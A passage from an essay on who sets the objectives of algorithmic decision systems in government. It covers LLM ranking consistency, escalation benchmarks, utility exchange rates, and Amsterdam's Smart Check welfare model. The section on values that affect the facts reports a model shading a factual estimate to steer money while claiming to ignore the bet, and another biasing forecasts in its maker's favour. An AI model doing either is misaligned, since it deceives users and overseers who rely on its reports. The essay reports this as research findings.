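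A follow-up by Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Rank?*, separates two kinds of inconsistency. A model can contradict itself within a run by ranking three households in a circle, as the three sentencing commissioners did with crimes. Or it can produce a different ranking each time. The researchers measure contradictions with

ζ = 1 − T / T_max

where T is the number of such circles and T_max is the largest number possible. Among 30 households at most 1,120 circles can occur, so a model that produces 112 scores 0.9. In tests on homeless households and emergency-room patients, Llama contradicted itself least, but Qwen gave the most stable rankings from run to run. More comparisons can stabilise a ranking, but they don't remove contradictions from the model's judgements. Nor does a high ζ show that a ranking is right, since a model that always put the richest household first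 would score 1.

### Advice on foreign policy

The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a research organisation in Washington, has compared how readily models recommend escalation. *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2025) describes 400 scenarios written by experts, such as a border dispute or a naval crisis. The researchers swapped the countries involved to produce 66,473 questions, which they put to seven models. Each question asked how a country should respond and offered two or three options.

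When researchers asked language models for advice on using force, the answers depended on the model, the country being advised and the options offered. Qwen2 and the smaller of two Llama models recommended force significantly more often than GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With only two options, Gemini 1.5, Qwen2 and the small Llama advised the United States and Britain to use force more than half the time, but no model did this for China, India or Russia. When the researchers added a threat of force as a middle option, Gemini mostly chose that instead.

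In *Asking AI How to Respond to a Foreign Policy Decision*, Atalan, Jensen and Reynolds attribute the differences between models mainly to training data and later adjustments. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024) suggests, without testing the idea, that models learn to escalate from a scholarly literature that is mostly about escalation.

The benchmark has no correct answers, as its designers acknowledge, so a high rate of escalation is not in itself an error. The tests date from December 2024, and developers have since replaced the models tested. CSIS's *The AI Escalation Danger Trump and Xi Must Address* reports a later study in which DeepSeek recommended using nuclear weapons in more than 10% of crisis scenarios. The article warns particularly about Chinese models, though it also reports that two American models, Llama 3.1 and Gemini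 1.5, were about as escalatory as the Chinese model Qwen2.

### Sanctions: screening and advice

AI can do two very different jobs in sanctions work. The first is screening, or checking whether a customer, cargo or payment involves someone already on a sanctions list. Banks have long used name-matching software for this. The second is advising a government on whom to sanction and why.

Screening payments involves a tradeoff between catching listed people and delaying innocent payments, but people agree on what counts as a correct answer. Suppose a bank handles a million payments, of which 100 involve a listed person. A loose setting catches 95 of them and delays 20,000 innocent payments, while a strict one catches 80 and delays 2,000. The loose setting therefore adds 1,200 delays for each extra catch. Officials can argue about whether that is acceptable, and later investigation can show which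 matches were real.

Advice on new sanctions has no such check. If an official asks which Russian bank to sanction next, a model could name one that pays for imported microchips or one where oligarchs keep their money, depending on which aim of sanctions it assumes. It can write a persuasive paragraph for either, and senators who disagree about the aim might accept the same paragraph. The CSIS benchmark can't reveal this problem because it measures how forceful the advice is and ignores its aim. It codes sanctions on foreign leaders as a "middle" level of intervention, along with small shipments of military supplies.

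Chatham House's *Disruption Anticipated* (2018) made a similar distinction, predicting that AI would monitor treaty compliance and inform policymakers while people made the decisions. That distinction may be hard to maintain in practice. Jensen and colleagues note that the State Department has set up a hub to encourage staff to experiment with AI in diplomatic work. An official who asks a chatbot to draft a memo on options has already let it choose which options to include, though the hub's existence doesn't show that anyone there uses a model to choose sanctions targets.

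### Ten American lives

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tried to measure the tradeoffs inside models directly. They showed 23 models pairs of outcomes, asked which state of the world each would prefer, and allowed only "A" or "B" as an answer. They then gave each outcome x an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), chosen so that the formula

P(x preferred to y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

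matched the model's choices as closely as possible. Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the averages are 1 and 0 and both variances are 0.5, for example, the model should choose x 84% of the time.

Larger models fitted this description better. Their preferences were cyclic (A over B, B over C, and C over A) less than 1% of the time, and they answered open-ended questions with the option that had the highest estimated utility more than 60% of the time. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) also concludes that models' values have a measurable structure.

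To get exchange rates, Mazeika and colleagues varied the number of people, N, who benefit, and fitted a curve for each group:

U(N) = a · ln N + b

If two countries have the same a, the model is indifferent between N people in one and M in the other when

N / M = e^((b₂ − b₁) / a)

where b₁ belongs to the first country and b₂ to the second. For GPT-4o, the rate came out at roughly ten American lives to one Japanese life.

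This exchange rate is less reliable than it looks, because the formula divides by a, which measures how strongly the model's choices depend on the number of people involved. Suppose b₂ − b₁ is 0.23, a slight preference for the second country. The exchange rate is 1.26 if a is 1, but 10 if a is 0.1. A model whose choices depend little on the number of people can therefore appear to value Americans far less than Japanese people when it only slightly prefers Japan.

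The wording of the question also affects the results. The original question asked which state of the world the model preferred, without saying that the people in the other option would die. In a repeat of the experiment, GPT-4o's rate was about six American lives to one Japanese life with the original wording, and 1.7 to one when the question stated that those people would die.

Other studies suggest which changes in wording matter. *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) rewrote its prompts in five ways and found that models' value-guided decisions varied by only about 2%. *Implicit Values Embedded in How Humans and LLMs Complete Subjective Everyday Tasks* (2025) also found that paraphrasing changed little, but reordering multiple-choice options substantially changed the choices of all six models it tested. *Cash or Comfort?* (2025) asked how much money would make up for an inconvenience to the user,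 and found that switching from English to another language sometimes raised the amount a hundredfold. An agency probably doesn't need to worry about synonyms, but if it works in two languages, its system may apply a different policy in each.

### Values that affect the facts

An agency might respond by writing the formula itself and using a language model only for factual estimates, such as each firm's chance of repayment. This is safer, but a model's values can also affect its estimates. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) asked models how many spots all the world's giraffes have. They told the models that an estimate on one side of a threshold would send money to a good cause, and one on the other side would send it to a bad cause. For Claude Opus 4.6, the good cause would get the money if the estimate was below 40 million. The model first estimated 54 million, then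 revised this down to 36 million while claiming to ignore the bet.

Newer models have similar faults in more realistic tasks. Claude Opus 4.8 estimated a lower chance that the AI bubble would burst when the user was considering investing in Anthropic, Claude's maker, than when the user was considering OpenAI. GPT models showed no such bias. Many of the effects were small, and nobody has tested models this way on loans or benefits. Still, if a model raised its estimate of firm A's chance of repayment from 0.5 to 0.6 because the firm was sympathetic, firm A would pass a cut-off that officials had set to exclude it, and the formula would look as neutral as before.

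### What words can do

Formulas also have gaps, and words are sometimes a better way to fill them. Boston's formula for school start times left out disruption to families because nobody had defined a variable for it. A prompt can address this in one line, such as "avoid large changes for families with young children." It can also include exceptions, explain why a rule exists and list several aims, and a model can apply these instructions to a letter from an applicant whose situation no designer foresaw. A capable model can also ask an official what an instruction meant, as a system uncertain about its objective should.

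Some evidence supports this view. When Betley and colleagues had coding agents grade answers labelled with the names of different AI models, the agents favoured answers with certain labels. Telling the agents to be fair removed the bias in Anthropic's agent but not in OpenAI's. In *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026), models tended to overestimate what people would pay, but their estimates came closer to human valuations when they were told that the user had previously preferred cheaper options. Mazeika and colleagues retrained a model to match the preferences of a simulated citizens' assembly, which reduced its political bias even in situations outside the training data. Developers can therefore change the tendencies that fill gaps in instructions, provided somebody decides what those tendencies should be.

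Most of the experiments that make models look bad also gave them no chance to ask questions. Lavingia's script required a label for every contract, and Mazeika and colleagues accepted only a letter as an answer. Models sometimes objected anyway. GPT-4 at first declined to choose between homeless households, saying it wasn't qualified, and the researchers repeated the request until it chose. In the CSIS tests, a model advising South Korea in a crisis proposed a fourth option, renewed diplomacy combined with defensive readiness. It named a threat of force only as the least bad of the three options offered, but the researchers recorded the threat as its answer.

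These objections show that models can flag a bad question, but they don't show that models reliably flag a tradeoff the question leaves out. Most of the models tested on housing for homeless people chose between need and outcome without mentioning the choice. Conversation seems to help, as it did in the simulated talks about San Francisco's school timetable, although the program there had only one client to satisfy.

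A prompt can also state a weight. If the official adds that each saved job is worth two percentage points of repayment chance, the model should choose firm A, because the firms tie at 1.33 points per job. If officials can't agree on a number, they can still find out which one the model is using. They could keep firm B at 10 jobs and a 0.9 chance of repayment, and lower firm A's chance until the model switches to B. If it switches at 0.6, it is trading 30 points of repayment chance for 30 more jobs, or one point per job. If it switches at 0.3 when they reverse the order of the firms, the weight has changed to two points per job, so the prompt has not fixed it.

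## Who may set the objective

An official who finds that a language model treats a saved job as worth one percentage point of repayment chance can tell it to use two, but she may not have the right to. An objective is well chosen if pursuing it would serve the policy's purposes. It is authorised if somebody with the power to decide has knowingly chosen it, including how much of one aim it gives up for another. If a programmer guesses the weight that a minister would have picked after a month of hearings, that weight is still unauthorised. An authorised weight can also be a poor one. The transplant network's Board had clear authority to raise the weight on placement efficiency for lungs, but it acted on weak evidence.

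### From the legislature to the engineer

In *Rulemaking and Inscrutable Automated Decision Tools*, the law professor Katherine Strandburg divides the work of a large decision system among three groups. Agenda setters choose the goals, and in a democracy the public is the ultimate agenda setter. Rulemakers turn the goals into criteria, which adjudicators apply to individual cases. Someone who designs an algorithm does the rulemakers' work, because the design determines which facts count and how much.

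A US agency that writes a regulation must ordinarily publish a draft, explain it and take public comments. An agency that buys software usually does none of this. *Procurement as Policy* (Mulligan and Bamberger 2019) points out that federal rulemaking law exempts contracts. Procurement law has its own safeguards, but they mostly concern price and fair competition. A losing bidder can generally challenge the purchase, but the people the software will score cannot.

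Suppose a legislature votes money to "support viable employers". The agency invites bids for software that ranks applicants by viability. The winning contractor has records of loan defaults but none of jobs saved, so it supplies a model that predicts default. One of its engineers defines default as 90 days without a payment and picks a cut-off. The scheme now lends to firms that are likely to repay, and employment is no longer part of the objective, although no legislator voted to remove it. The contractor took the decisive step because of the data it happened to own. Strandburg calls such records "found data", meaning data collected for another purpose.

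Something similar happened in Wisconsin, where courts used a commercial tool called COMPAS to predict reoffending when they sentenced people. The state's supreme court prohibits courts from considering gender in sentencing. Yet when a defendant, Eric Loomis, challenged the tool, no court could establish how it used gender. In 2017 the federal government told the US Supreme Court that using gender raised a serious constitutional question, but that Loomis's case was the wrong one for answering it because it was unclear how COMPAS accounted for gender. Mulligan and Bamberger conclude that Wisconsin had let the vendor decide how to use gender.

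In one study, Robert Brauneis and Ellen Goodman sent public records requests to 42 agencies in 23 states about six algorithmic programs. Only Allegheny County supplied its algorithm and a detailed account of how developers had built it. Most of the agencies had no record of what problem the model should solve or how to measure its success. These agencies had bought a product that already contained an objective, without deliberately delegating the choice to anyone.

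Public agencies often buy AI tools from commercial vendors. *Public Procurement for Responsible AI?* (2024) quotes a US senator as saying in 2023 that vendors had supplied over half of the AI tools federal agencies use, and reports that experts expect the share to be higher in states and cities. Tech Policy Press's *Want accountable AI in government?* adds that local governments may acquire some tools without the usual tender.

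Even when an agency gives a clear instruction, the engineer still has to make policy choices. In 2002 the US Department of Agriculture barred several grocery stores from accepting food stamps after its software flagged their sales as probable fraud. The suspicious signs included large purchases minutes apart and totals in whole dollars. The customers were mostly East African immigrants, who often lacked cars, shopped in groups and ordered halal meat by the dollar instead of the pound. Everybody agreed that the software should catch fraud, but the choice to use one model of normal shopping for the whole country hurt these stores. That choice probably looked like a statistical question to whoever made it.

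Mulligan and Bamberger want agencies to treat such choices as policymaking, with published reasons and public input, and to get help from a shared team of government technologists. They also want software to show its value-laden settings to the staff who use it, so that staff can question those settings. This would slow purchases, and few agencies could do it for every setting, but it would be reasonable at least for the settings that change who gets what.

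### Smart Check

Amsterdam did most of what these scholars recommend. The Netherlands had good reason to be careful because its national government, using a risk-profiling algorithm, had wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of childcare benefits fraud. The cabinet resigned over it in 2021. In 2019 Amsterdam began to design Smart Check, a model for selecting welfare applications to investigate. The city later gave several versions of it to journalists from Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw. The fullest account is *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), the MIT Technology Review story as republished by the Pulitzer Center.

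Recipients of social assistance must repay any benefits they weren't entitled to, which can push them into debt. According to Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025), the city aimed to prevent such debts rather than catch as many fraudsters as possible. Officials also wanted to investigate fewer people. Investigators can demand bank statements and visit homes unannounced, and they found no wrongdoing in more than half of their investigations of applications. The city projected that the model would keep up to 125 people a year out of debt collection and save €2.4 million.

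The model was trained on 3,400 past investigations and scored each application on 15 characteristics, such as assets and earlier benefits. A score above 0.56 triggered an investigation. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives the first version's results on four measures of fairness for Dutch citizens and others.

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
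|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of all applicants wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share flagged among those who did not merit investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of flagged applicants who did not merit investigation | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The first three measures show a bias against non-Dutch applicants. The last one shows a bias against Dutch applicants, because a flag on a Dutch person's application was more likely to be a mistake. The city chose to equalise the second measure, to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. It had good reasons, but this was a choice about justice made by the project's own staff.

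### The consultation

The city's data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte all approved the project. The Participation Council, a 15-member advisory body that includes benefit recipients and their advocates, opposed it. Officials first presented the plan to the council in autumn 2021. After its comments, they cut the number of variables and removed some that might cause bias, including age. The members remained opposed, and in March 2022 they wrote that the experiment "affects the fundamental rights of citizens and should be discontinued". They argued that scoring every applicant was disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

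The city went ahead and, in May 2022, ran the first version on recent applications. Investigators checked the results without any consequences for the applicants. People with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as people with a Western one. The developers then reweighted the training data. Among past applicants who had merited investigation, they gave less weight to those with a non-Western nationality and more to those with a Western one, and they did the reverse among applicants who had not merited it. This nearly closed the gap. The city also measured its caseworkers' bias, which agencies rarely do.

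| Who was more likely to be wrongly flagged | By nationality | By sex |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Dutch | Women |
| First model | Non-Dutch, by 30% | Men, by 14% |
| Reweighted model, in tests | About equal | Men |
| Reweighted model, in the live pilot | Dutch | Women, by 22% |

The live pilot in mid-2023 covered nearly 1,600 applications. Smart Check flagged more people than caseworkers had, and it was no better at picking the right ones. Lighthouse Reports could not fully explain why the bias had reversed, and some of the reversal may be due to chance because there were so few applications. Hilde Weerts, interviewed in Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won’t fix algorithmic discrimination*, says that you can really determine discrimination only after it has occurred. Smart Check is a good example because it had passed its tests.

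The rise in investigations is easier to explain. By the algebra of the loan scheme, a cut-off of 0.56 implies that a needless investigation is about 1.27 times as bad as a justified one is good, provided that a score of 0.56 really means a 56% chance. It almost certainly didn't, because more than half of the cases in the training data had merited investigation, whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people. If the true shares meriting investigation were 50% in the training data and 7% in practice, and nothing else differed, a score of 0.56 would mean a chance of about 9%. The same cut-off would then imply that one justified investigation was worth about ten needless ones. This is a rough illustration, but such an exchange rate would have contradicted the city's wish to investigate fewer people, and it could have arisen without anyone intending it.

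In November 2023, Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, ended the pilot. Some of his staff had wanted another year to improve the model. He later said he would have found it very difficult to justify an algorithm with an enormous bias. The project had cost roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

### What the claimants could change

The Participation Council could influence the model's variables but not its purpose. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, says there was too much emotion in the group and doubts that the members would ever have approved it. He may be right that they wouldn't have, but their main objection was to scoring applicants at all, which officials could not answer by dropping age from the list of variables. Someone who thought Smart Check disproportionate could have opposed it even if it had worked perfectly.

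Advocates for recipients wanted the city to work on other problems, such as the rising cost of living and excessive paperwork. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights campaigner who advised the city, asked why it didn't build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to welfare but had not applied. That system might use much of the same data for nearly the opposite purpose. Claimants could have proposed it if the city had consulted them before choosing an aim. Fontes and Jansen (2025), in *Discussing AI and Ethics with Local Communities*, are hopeful that public participation in Amsterdam's AI can help people deliberate on values and trade-offs, but this depends on which trade-offs are still undecided when the meetings start.

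The elected city council had even less influence than the claimants. Its members learned of the project in March 2023, the month the pilot was due to begin. Elisabeth IJmker, a Green councillor, felt that officials were informing the council instead of asking it to vote. The civil servants set the objective conscientiously and with unusual openness, but neither the council nor the claimants' representatives had authorised it.

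### Councillors or claimants

There is a strong case that elected bodies should fix the weights. Smart Check mattered to taxpayers as well as applicants, and a council of recipients can't represent both. Voters can also remove a councillor whose priorities they dislike. IJmker thought that the city had never settled political questions, such as what kinds of profiling it found acceptable, and that no checklist could settle them.

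The usual objection that councillors lack the time and expertise to set a model's parameters is weaker than it sounds, because a council doesn't have to choose a number like 0.56. It could vote to accept, at the margin, two needless investigations for each justified one. The engineers would then have to flag an application only if its chance of meriting investigation was above one third, and check that their scores were real probabilities. A vote on a list of aims alone, like Boston's, would leave this choice to the people who run the software. The other usual objection is that some compromises last only while nobody states a weight.

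Others would give the decision to the people a system affects, who are harmed by its mistakes and know most about them. Elissa Redmiles, a computer scientist at Georgetown University, told the journalists in Amsterdam that such systems only work when people buy into them. A veto would give those people more power than a say in the decision. If the Participation Council had held a veto in March 2022, the city would have saved money and spared some people a needless investigation.

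But a veto leaves the existing process in place. Amsterdam went back to one in which caseworkers wrongly flagged women and Dutch citizens more often than others. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on Smart Check, calls this "a decision to go back to the analog process". Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member of the Participation Council, replied that her group had always said the existing process was discriminatory. The city might never have measured its caseworkers' biases without the Smart Check project. It promised a report on them but has postponed it several times.

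It is also hard to say who counts as affected. The people most affected by economic sanctions live in the target country. They don't vote in the country that imposes the sanctions, and no government would let them veto an attempt to coerce their rulers. A limit on civilian harm could protect them, but someone else would have to set it.

As a compromise, a city could require its elected councillors to vote if the claimants' council objects. In Amsterdam, this would have brought Smart Check before the city council a year earlier, while its purpose could still be changed.

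### Who owns the means of prediction

Maximilian Kasy, an economist at Oxford, thinks that procedures of this kind matter less than ownership. *The Means of Prediction and the Production Function of AI* (Kasy, 2026) summarises his book on the subject. He argues that most controversial systems do what their owners want, and that the controversy is about the objective itself. In practice, the people who control the "means of prediction" (data, computing power, expertise and energy) choose the objective.

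Kasy doubts that privacy rights can shift this control to individuals. Suppose 10,000 people share their health records with an insurer, which stores them in a way that prevents anyone from being identified. The insurer learns that people with a certain mix of publicly known characteristics have a 20% chance of a disease, compared with 5% for everyone else. It then refuses to cover anyone with that mix, including people who kept their own records private. Because individually harmless decisions to share data can together affect people who refused, Kasy concludes that control has to be collective. He proposes citizens' bodies chosen by lot, like juries, or a system in which people vote on each issue or delegate their vote to someone they trust.

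Autor (2026), an MIT economist who reviewed Kasy's book, finds its central claim almost self-evidently correct. He agrees that ordinary citizens can judge an objective without understanding the algorithm, much as they can vote on who has right of way at a crossing without being automotive engineers. But he expects some readers to scoff at Kasy's faith in democracy, and he notes that Kasy doesn't fully address whether the argument is about AI or about corporate power in general. Kasy wants citizens to have more than the "mere consulting role" that participatory design often gives them, a phrase that fairly describes the Participation Council's role.

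Kasy's argument fits COMPAS well, because the vendor controlled the model and the state couldn't say how it worked. It fits language models even better, because few governments could afford to train a leading model and, as Kasy points out, the owners' values enter most explicitly in the later stages of training. Amsterdam is a harder case for him. The city held the data, employed the data scientists and built a model so small that computing power can hardly have mattered, but the claimants still had no control over its purpose. Public ownership of the means of prediction therefore isn't enough, though Kasy could reply that he wants the people affected to control them, which is a stronger demand than city ownership. For benefits, taxes and child welfare, where agencies already hold the essential data, a government that wants to choose its own objectives mainly needs to hire people who can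 build the models.

### Deciding without individual predictions

All three positions assume that a system with the right objective would be acceptable. *Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) rejects this assumption for systems that use machine learning to predict what a person will do or what will happen to them, and then make a decision about that person. It treats such systems as illegitimate by default, until the developer shows otherwise. The argument does not cover software that applies written eligibility rules. Smart Check is a borderline case, since it predicted what an investigator would find in an existing application.

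They list seven flaws. Some are familiar from health costs and bail, such as poor proxies and the gap between a good prediction and a good decision. Others concern accuracy in use. One company reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 for its tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, but a later study found 0.63. People also respond to predictions. A proposed score for allocating kidneys was based on how many years a transplant would add. It would have given some patients a reason to neglect their kidneys, because they stood a better chance of a transplant if their kidneys failed while they were young. Finally, an agency that gives everyone a proper chance to contest a decision loses much of the expected savings from automation.

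The critics checked eight well-known systems for each flaw and found at least partial evidence in all 56 combinations of system and flaw. This result is less conclusive than it looks because they drew the flaws from past controversies and at the same time picked particularly consequential systems, several of which had been controversial. It does show that the flaws are common enough for an agency to look for them before it buys a system.

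Their argument about authority is more original. With these systems, whatever predicts the target most accurately becomes the policy, so people can deliberate only about the choice of target. They contrast this with the first months of Covid-19 vaccination in the United States, when officials announced categories, such as health workers and the elderly, rather than ranking everyone by predicted risk of death. People could argue about the order and work out roughly when their turn would come. Health workers went early partly because they were at risk and partly because people felt they had earned it. Zezulka and Genin (2025), in *Prediction performativity and potential outcomes*, make the related demand that a prediction used to allocate social goods must be able to serve as a reason the public could broadly accept. A prediction that a sick person will cost less next year is a poor reason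 to deny them a nurse.

However, a score can include considerations other than prediction. The lung formula gives points to people who have donated an organ, and the public can read and dispute the number of points. The objection is strongest against systems that only predict one outcome.

The main reply is that every alternative makes mistakes too. Jiahao Chen, an ethical-AI consultant, asked of Amsterdam, "Why do we hold AI systems to a higher standard than human agents?" Strandburg gives part of an answer, that human judgement isn't trusted under the law either, and officials must give reasons because nobody can see into their minds. But giving reasons doesn't remove bias, as Amsterdam's caseworkers show, and in Allegheny County racial disparities in screening fell after the algorithm was introduced.

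Wang and colleagues accept that human judgement is noisy and biased, and that categories are crude and tend to favour organised groups. They suggest designing better algorithms and categories, reforming institutions so there is less to ration, and holding lotteries among people who meet a minimum standard. A lottery works well for college places when nobody can tell which of the qualified applicants will do best. It is less attractive for allocating burdens such as fraud investigations. If Amsterdam had chosen applications to investigate at random, every group would have faced the same risk of investigation, but with a fraud rate of 3%, about 97 in every 100 investigations would have found no fraud.

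The critics also concede that a flawed system may be legitimate if every alternative would do serious harm, so the two sides are closer than the word "illegitimate" suggests. Both need a comparison between the system and what it would replace, but they disagree about who should have to produce it. Putting the burden on the agency seems right, because it has data that the people it scores lack. Amsterdam accepted that burden, and the comparison led it to end the project.

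### What agencies have to disclose

Nobody can challenge an objective without knowing what it is. The Dutch Algorithm Register, a public register of government algorithms, describes Smart Check in an entry titled *Researchworthiness*. The entry gives three purposes: preventing unlawful benefits and the debts they cause, sparing people needless investigations, and keeping welfare affordable. It also lists the data sources and explains which employees review the result. It omits the cut-off, the measure of fairness and how much of one purpose the city would give up for another. The city last edited the entry in September 2025, two years after the pilot, but the entry still lists as an advantage that the model is better than staff at choosing whom to investigate.

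Canada's directive on automated decisions has a similar gap. Its most relevant clause, as amended in 2023 and quoted by Shen and colleagues, requires departments to publish information on how effectively and efficiently a system meets the programme's objectives. A department could report excellent results under it without saying how the software weighs one objective against another.

European data protection law entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions, though scholars disagree about what this means in practice. The right mainly covers decisions that a machine makes alone, so it may not apply to a system like Smart Check, which recommends an investigation and leaves the decision to staff. The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, adds a duty to register high-risk systems with the European Commission. In the United States, the exemption for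 contracts is one obstacle. Another is that the Internal Revenue Service has described its predictive models as "internal enforcement policy" that needs no public feedback, even though its choice of target determines which taxpayers it audits.

A register entry could state the objective briefly. For Smart Check, it could have stated that the model predicted whether past investigators would have found an application worth investigating, that it flagged applications scoring above 0.56, that staff had chosen to equalise the share of each group wrongly flagged, and that the city council had not voted on any of this.
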